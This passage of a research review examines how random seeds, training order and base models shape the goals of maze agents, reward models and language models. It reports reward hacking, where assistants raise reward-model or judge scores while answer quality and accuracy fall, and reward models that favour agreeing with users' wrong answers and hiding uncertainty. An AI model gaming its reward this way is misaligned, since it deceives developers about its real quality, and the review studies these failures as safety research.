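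The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their seed, which set both their starting weights and the mazes they trained on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent for 10 million steps to make sure its performance had levelled off, then tested them all in the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

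When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference. This agrees with the original result. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most were as skilful as before. A developer who finds that agents share an error in one unfamiliar situation therefore cannot assume that they will behave alike in another.

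The way the agents receive colour explains this. A digital picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
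| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

During training, an agent can earn the same reward by using either the red channel or the green one to find the yellow line. Suppose it comes to rely on the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line, so it goes to the gem as if it cared about colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both and can go to the line as if it cared about shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would instead go to the gem when the line is green, and could go to the line when it is red.

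If this is right, an agent's choice in one test should predict its choice in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and found that their preference between a green line and a red line explained 56% of the variance in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line. So the maze agents come much closer than Jordan's image classifiers to having stable dispositions that differ between training runs.

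The error that most agents seemed to share also depended on the backgrounds. The original backgrounds contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which probably pushed most agents towards the same colour channel. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split over the red line much as they did over the green line. A background detail unrelated to the reward can therefore determine whether all runs make the same error or behave differently from one another.

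Colour channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel contains anything. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected the agents to agree, but the agents split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line or a red gem. The researchers say they cannot explain why.

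To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so this preference was not sampling noise. But they searched through 22 measurements for each agent, which is likely to turn up something odd. One case is also weak evidence of how common such agents are, since it is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. Still, if the true rate is 1 in 512, a developer who trained 100 agents would have only an 18% chance of seeing even one.

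Agents trained from different seeds can also differ in ways that don't show in their behavior in the training environment. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), 100 agents learned to imitate the same expert from different seeds. They fell into 10 groups, and agents within each group behaved identically in that environment, but some agents in the same group relied on different features of their input.

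### Goals that follow the training history

When developers train a model in stages, goals learned in an earlier stage might persist through the last one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in a maze. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of every agent on a second goal, chosen from the eight that were red or black. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

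They tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a training goal. Each agent met each pair in 100 mazes. Training had rewarded the agents only for reaching one object at a time, so it did not require their choices between two objects to be consistent with one another.

To find out whether they did, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ is

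$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

Apart from its scale, this is the formula that reward models use for human choices. It strongly restricts an agent's behaviour. If the agent chooses a cross over a ring three times as often as the reverse, and a ring over a diamond twice as often, then it must choose the cross over the diamond six times as often, or 86% of the time. If an agent had those first two preferences but preferred the diamond to the cross, no set of scores would fit its choices.

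Brown and Young worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, whereas random choices would have given about 50%. The 89.73% is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even over objects they had never encountered. But this coherence may be easy to achieve. An agent that always went to whichever object looked more like its training goal would also pass the test, because its choices would follow a score for resemblance.

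The scores depended on what the agent learned first. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training also interfered with the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned that a tone means food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

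### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, written $w$. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that records its colour and shape, and gives the object the value $\phi \cdot S w$. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and represents how strongly each feature affects learning and how far training on one feature spills over to another. To predict an agent's preferences, the method simulates its training stage by stage, adjusting $w$ in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to go to the current goal, until the goal's value reaches a fixed target $1/\tau$. If no other object is present in training, a completed stage with goal $g$ changes $w$ to

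$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g.$$

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of the target, and the rest of the formula distributes that shortfall among the goal's features.

A simplified case shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, none spills over to another, every value starts at 0 and the target is 1. A red diamond has a shortfall of 1, so red and diamond each receive 0.5. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross each receive 0.25.

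| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, diamonds keep their value, red gains value, and crosses gain only half as much as they would have without the first stage. Reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes. If the goals shared no features, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end up at 0.5 in either order. The real agents also showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

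The first two agents in the table both value a red cross at exactly 1, but only one of them values diamonds. They would do equally well on the task they trained on last, so a test of that task would not distinguish them.

Brown and Young fitted the full method to all 298 agents, using 57 adjustable numbers in total, and compared it with versions that used less information about each agent's history. The table shows the share of clear-cut pairs in which each version correctly identified the favourite. The last column excludes episodes in which an agent reached neither object, so it measures only preference.

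| What the method knows | All outcomes | Preference alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage, in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Every stage, but not the order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Only the last stage | 77.28% | 71.69% |

Knowing the earlier stage clearly helps, but knowing the order adds less than one percentage point. So order effects, though real, account for little of the overall variation. These figures come from the agents Brown and Young used to fit the method, but its average error was hardly larger on held-out agents. It also worked fairly well when they fitted it to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones, with about half the error of random guessing.

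Brown and Young conclude that the values of such agents are "path dependent", but their finding differs from Ramanauskas and Şimşek's because Brown and Young deliberately changed what the agents trained on. They used only one seed for each training history. Although they point out that their many similar histories partly make up for this, their data cannot show how much two agents with the same history would differ, or how much of the method's remaining error is due to luck. Their finding is still encouraging for developers, who cannot predict the effect of a seed but do know what they trained a model on and in what order.

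The two studies also differ on which features matter. Shape usually had more influence than colour in Brown and Young's agents, while colour usually had more influence in the earlier mazes. Among the features Brown and Young tested, crosses were the strongest and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. The studies used different networks and drew their objects differently, so neither result supports a general rule about what agents prefer.

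### Whether an object in a maze is a goal

All these agents chose between things they could see, and it is debatable whether we can infer anything about values from such choices. An agent that finds yellow lines through the green channel is using an easy way to recognise its target and has no particular preference for green. Similarly, two robots might both aim to pick up litter but treat a yellow leaf differently because one recognises litter by colour and the other by shape. We would say they disagree about what counts as litter, and we would fix their vision. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that their observations may matter only for toy problems, since real images rarely contain such pure colours.

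Some game-playing agents fail in ways that are harder to explain by faulty vision. Langosco and colleagues built a maze where agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves rather than as a means of opening chests. But it also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying, so vision was still part of the problem.

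Shah and colleagues give a cleaner example. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no points. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have collected more apples. It could evidently tell shields from apples, but it overvalued shields once they were worthless, which is closer to what people mean by having the wrong values. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced mazes without monsters, and they generalised correctly.

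In both examples, however, the agents collected too many keys or shields because of what their training levels contained, not because of chance. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with every seed they used. The best evidence that the seed alone can change a capable agent's goal comes from the yellow lines, where the goal is closest to a mere visual cue.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each shows only how well some formal model fits a system. Brown and Young's 89.73% is such a measure, so it does not prove that the agents want anything. The scores are still useful for predicting what an agent will do next, but only within this family of mazes.

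Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese near the top right-hand corner. In 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the place where the paths divided, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. This fits Belrose and Pope's picture, in which different situations trigger different habits, better than it fits a single stored objective.

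Yet Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the cheese's position and worked like a movable target. When they replaced this activity with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a location they chose, although it was hard to steer to some locations, especially those far from its usual route to the corner. The agent could still navigate the maze while heading somewhere new, so even in this small network, its destination was partly separate from its ability to navigate.

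## Whether reward models trained on the same preferences agree in use

A game can compute its reward exactly, but a chat assistant usually gets its reward from a reward model, which may be underspecified. Chance would then partly determine what the assistant learns to aim for. Reward models are a natural place to look for underspecification because they only rank some answers above others.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

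The logistic formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. To fit it, developers usually give a pretrained language model a final layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training lowers the loss

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big).$$

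*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences between scores. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss.

Because people always compare two answers to the same prompt, their choices cannot distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. This ambiguity is harmless when the reward model picks the best of several answers, since all of them gain the same amount. It is also harmless in reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, with a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. The ideal result is

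$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}.$$

Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Training with two reward models that differ only in this way would produce identical assistants, much as Ng and colleagues' shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged.

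The constant does matter when researchers combine several reward models. If one model adds 5 points to every answer, its score will never be the lowest, so it will have no effect when they take the minimum score. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Ambiguity is harmful when it affects the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons can determine a reward, but they assumed unlimited comparisons of every possible pair. Real collections contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and most possible answers resemble none of them. Suppose people have only compared summaries of two or three sentences. One reward model may give a ten-sentence summary a high score and another a low one, and both will fit the data.

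### Twenty-five reward models for each task

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include D'Amour and Heller, reported the first direct test of whether this happens. The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

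For one task, people had compared summaries of Reddit posts. For another, they had chosen the more helpful of two replies from a digital assistant. A third task was to score news summaries for consistency with the original article, using labels on single examples instead of comparisons. Within each task and size, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

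Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write several outputs for each prompt and had each reward model pick the one it scored highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same one of 16 outputs. Random choices would have matched about 6% of the time.

| Task and number of parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
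|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpful replies, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpful replies, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. The pretraining seed clearly mattered, as it did in Yang and Park's artificial world. The fine-tuning seed also mattered, and it mattered more in the larger models.

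The figures in this table are less dramatic than they look, and they do not by themselves establish that the reward models agreed on familiar data and diverged on unfamiliar data. Models that are right about 70% of the time can disagree often on familiar data and still have the same overall accuracy. When choosing between only two outputs, those with different pretraining seeds already disagreed on about one prompt in five. Picking the best of 16 gives them many more chances to differ, and the top candidates must often have been nearly as good as each other.

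The scores show more clearly how serious the disagreement was. The 3-billion-parameter reward models for summaries gave an ordinary summary an average score of 0.67. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 with the model that picked it, 2.63 with models that shared its pretraining seed, and 2.35 with models that had a different one. The improvement over an ordinary summary was therefore about 76% as large when scored by models with a different pretraining seed as when scored by the model that picked the summary. By those models' scores, the chosen summaries were still much better than average, but the model that picked them had overrated them.

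### Why optimisation widens the disagreement

Some overrating is inevitable whenever a reward model picks a winner. Each score reflects the quality of the answer plus some error, and an answer with a large error in its favour is more likely to come out on top. A second reward model with different errors has no reason to be wrong about that same answer, so it gives a lower score. The more candidates there are, the larger the winning error tends to be. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect. If errors average out to zero for each prompt and very large ones are rare enough, the expected amount by which a score overstates the quality of the best of $K$ answers is at most

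$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ measures the spread of the errors. Going from 4 candidates to 64 triples $\log K$ and so raises the limit by a factor of about 1.7. In Eisenstein and colleagues' largest summary models, the gap between the chooser's score and the score from models with other pretraining seeds doubled over the same range, from 0.27 to 0.53.

Reinforcement learning adds a second cause of disagreement, because it changes which answers the reward model scores. The language model learns to write whatever scores well, and its answers drift away from the kind of text people compared. The comparisons provide little evidence about which of these answers is better, and the language model has been trained on one reward model's extrapolations from those comparisons.

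Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement by taking five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during the language model's training and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on. It fell furthest when the penalty for drifting was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. The number of summaries stayed at five, so extra candidates cannot explain the fall. Part of the fall may occur because a language model's outputs often become more alike during this kind of training, which makes them harder to rank. Still, it is the study's best evidence that reward models trained on the same human judgements disagree more as outputs move further from the training data.

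### What averaging repaired and what it left

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and a part $u_j$ that is independent for each. The variance of the averaged error is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}.$$

If the part of the error that reward models share has a variance of 1 and the part separate to each model has a variance of 4, the error of a single model has a variance of 5. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 1.8, but averaging more models can never bring it below 1, because they all share that part of the error.

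Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the models shared a pretraining seed, and in others they did not. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the answer an ensemble picked higher than an ordinary output from the same language model.

| Picking with 3-billion-parameter models | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
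|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones and might have shared their mistakes, so the paper also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had never seen those comparisons, as an evaluator. Ensembles again beat single reward models. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also beat the other kind on summaries, but the difference was not significant for picking helpful replies.

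Averaging reward models helped most where single reward models failed worst. When the penalty for drifting is weak, a language model can engage in reward hacking, raising its score without giving better answers. The researchers trained the assistant with the smallest reward models and scored it with the larger one. When they cut the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.025, the assistant's average score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an average of five that shared a pretraining seed, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 with an average of five that had different pretraining seeds.

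Some failures survived even in the most varied ensembles:

- Assistants trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. About 8% of the replies in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but after training the share was about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, though nothing close to that long.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original post.
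- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

The lists are the most interesting case for the threat model because the comparisons contained no preference for them. The bias toward lists must have come from how the reward models generalized to new text. The share of lists reached about 50% with only three of the five reward models, but it also did so with their average, so averaging passed on the majority's bias. The news summaries have a simpler explanation. A short, vague summary is rarely false, so rewarding consistency alone encourages such summaries, and a better reward model would not fix that.

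Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone can never reveal an error that all its members share. If five reward models all give an extra point to lists, for example, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were a point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement between reward models to flag answers that are unlike the training data. This is sensible, but agreement between the models does not show that an answer is good.

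Using more varied models does not reliably solve this either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged the answers of another model learning grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it found ways to get high scores from all the judges, and their combined score kept rising while accuracy fell, just as it had with a single judge.

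### Freedom and love

Overrating a long summary is a mistake about quality rather than a clear difference in values. A second line of research tests reward models' values more directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports how ten leading reward models scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preferences, one built on Gemma, Google's family of open language models, and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama model gave them to versions of "Freedom".

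Several of the same researchers then measured the difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They classified the answers with a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "family").

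When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This reversal matters because a general bias toward certain words would raise their rank for both questions. Christian and colleagues also tested five moral themes and found that several did not show this reversal. For example, the Llama models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma models did for both questions, so that result is weak evidence of a value.

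The differences in agency and communion had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43, which means the two group averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. If both groups followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both kinds of model put relationships first, so their values were far from opposite. On average, the Gemma models' top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 and 2.3.

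Christian and colleagues looked for the source of the split in the language models from which the reward models were built. The original pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not been trained on preference comparisons, showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words. They also compared the chat versions of the two families in 21 pairings, using models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size, which suggests that using bigger models would not remove these leanings.

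The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to substantially reduce the gap.

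More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models. One built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, leaned even further towards communion than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the other two did not close after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's two reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That developer's training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

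These results all come from one-word answers, and people rarely ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever. The gap could matter more in long answers that weigh independence against family, or it could disappear. A related study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), followed assistants built from two language models, with two sets of preferences and two training methods. Christian and colleagues report that it also found differences between the starting models, which shrank during training but did not disappear.

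### Chance in one study, the starting model in the other

Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the seed, so they measured variation between runs, much of which began in pretraining. Christian and colleagues kept the seeds fixed and changed the language model they started from. Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, design and developers, so choosing between them is a deliberate decision, and under D'Amour and colleagues' definition they would belong to two different pipelines. A developer who always starts from Llama might get the same lean towards freedom from every seed. As with any shared error, retraining with new seeds would not reveal the lean, and the developer would have to compare reward models built on different language models.

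Christian and colleagues describe the differences they found as systematic, unlike the idiosyncratic ones that a random seed produces. But they used fixed seeds, so they could not measure how much two Llama reward models would differ by chance, and Eisenstein and colleagues did not test for values like freedom and love. So nobody has yet shown that the pretraining seed alone can change which values a reward model favours. Eisenstein and colleagues have published all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so somebody could run the word test on reward models built from them.

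### Newer reward models and judges

Few tests on more recent models vary only the random seed. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons and found that they gave the same answers quite different scores. The difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer also varied between models, so a harmless added constant cannot explain the disagreement. However, the ten models shared one frozen Gemma network and differed only in their final layers. Such a layer usually has a single best fit, so some of the spread may come from stopping training after half a pass through the data. Ten reward models with every layer trained might differ more or less.

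Many developers now ask a language model to judge answers directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied how often such judges make the same mistakes. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between judges built on different language models. Errors were therefore less independent between judges with different seeds than between judges built on different models. But the correlation between the two Qwen judges was still well below 1, so they made many of their mistakes separately.

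Shared errors were more common among the best judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard benchmark, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be faulty labels in the benchmark, which would count against all three models. Even so, the result suggests that better judges from rival companies are not a dependable check on one another.

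In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing reward models' values separately from their skill. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. A reward model that then scores the wrong answer higher has the relevant knowledge but favours agreement over accuracy. All five reward models they tested did this at least some of the time.

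| Reward model | Built on | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa, an older model | 63% |

The three Skywork models came from the same training pipeline, so the underlying language model evidently makes a difference here too. But the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 differ by 27 points, far more than the 7 points between the two larger Skywork models. A reward model's training can therefore matter more than its underlying language model, which limits what we can conclude from Christian and colleagues.

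Fein and colleagues also found an error that all five reward models shared. When both answers were wrong, each model scored the confident one higher than the one that began "I'm not entirely sure". Training an assistant with any of them would reward it for hiding uncertainty. Ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal such problems to a developer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares leading open reward models and finds that their rank on a standard benchmark does not predict how strongly they favour stereotypes about gender or occupation.

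## Which value a language model learns from ambiguous examples

Reward models can inherit a leaning towards freedom or love from the language models they are built on. An assistant's values may similarly depend on its earlier training, because fine-tuning examples show what a good answer looks like but seldom why it is good. If an assistant learns to say it prefers cream cheese to Brie, it may have learned to like cheap things, American things, or just cream cheese.

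Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this example to test whether developers can choose which value a model learns. Large AI companies write long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers usually teach a model to follow such a document by fine-tuning it on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document describes. Li and colleagues added an earlier stage, called midtraining, which continues pretraining on synthetic documents (text written by another language model) about the spec and the reasons behind it. These synthetic documents look like ordinary web pages. In one from the published data set, Llama, "Meta's AI Assistant", reviews a Monterey Jack from a family creamery in California.

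### Two explanations for the same cheese

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same preferences about cheese. One spec explained these preferences as a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other as a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same chat transcripts about cheese.

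They tested the models in areas that the transcripts did not cover. They measured how much a model valued affordability by how often it preferred the cheaper of two unfamiliar options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and its attachment to America by how often it took a pro-American position on economic and cultural questions. Each model favoured the value that its documents had used to explain the cheese preferences.

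To test whether the documents alone could produce this effect, Li and colleagues trained further models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts. These models showed the intended value less often, so the cheese transcripts contributed to the effect. They moved the two original models toward different values, even though both models were trained on the same transcripts.

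This fits the persona account. A thrifty assistant and a patriotic one would both recommend cream cheese, so the transcripts don't distinguish between them, but the documents had already made the character they describe more probable. The transcripts then ruled out characters with other tastes in cheese, which raised that character's probability further.

The experiment shows that the cheese data is ambiguous, since two models trained on it learned different values. It doesn't show that chance alone would ever produce such a difference. The two models also read different documents, and each set of documents might lead to the same value every time. Li and colleagues trained every version with four seeds to check that the difference between the documents' effects was not due to luck. Their error bars show one standard error of the mean, which for four runs is half the standard deviation between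 runs, and four runs are too few to reveal an unusual outcome. Testing for chance variation would require training many copies on the cheese transcripts without any documents and checking whether some became thrifty and others patriotic.

### Repeating the cheese experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They were interested in whether the documents change what a model learns from the cheese, or whether reading about America simply makes a model more pro-American. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows a value. The quantity that separates the two possibilities is

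$$\big[T(\text{documents and cheese}) - T(\text{documents only})\big] - \big[T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{neither})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese transcripts on a model trained on the documents, and the second is the effect on a model that was not. If the effect of the transcripts does not depend on the documents, the difference is zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
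|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.04 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Granite | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive and none is clearly negative, so the phenomenon is probably real, but small and unreliable. It is clear for both values only in Granite. In Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, training on the affordability documents and then the cheese transcripts worked no better than training on the transcripts alone. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the models trained on the documents about America were more pro-American without the cheese transcripts than with them. Baines and colleagues had one run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, so part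 of the disagreement may come from their materials. Still, much of the apparent learning from ambiguous examples may be a direct effect of the documents.

### Crews, charters and a handful of clear examples

Baines and colleagues also built a larger experiment in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Others read about dispatchers who follow a charter, under which the work goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, regardless of cost, with further rules for ties. A control group read unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter, so both motives fitted every example.

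The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew when a different crew was cheaper. The model had been trained on 190 million tokens (words or word fragments) of documents. For the last two columns, 164 of the training examples, or 2%, separated the two motives.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
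|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost entirely determined which value the model learned. This effect was much stronger than the one for cheese, perhaps because the model had few prior associations with the fictional world, or because the documents described the same task as the test. But 164 clear examples were enough to make a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter usually pick the cheapest crew. Clear examples had a weaker effect in the other direction. They reduced how often the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%, which was still more often than it chose the charter's crew.

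In the persona account's formula, the 8,028 ambiguous examples don't change the relative probability of the two motives, so only the other 164 count. If each of those raised the odds of the profit motive over the charter by 10%, together they would multiply the odds by $1.1^{164}$, or about six million. Training is not exact Bayesian updating, and the charter documents did have some effect, since the model trained on them followed the charter 13% of the time rather than 5%. The game-playing agents in CoinRun responded similarly when the coin moved in 2% of their levels.

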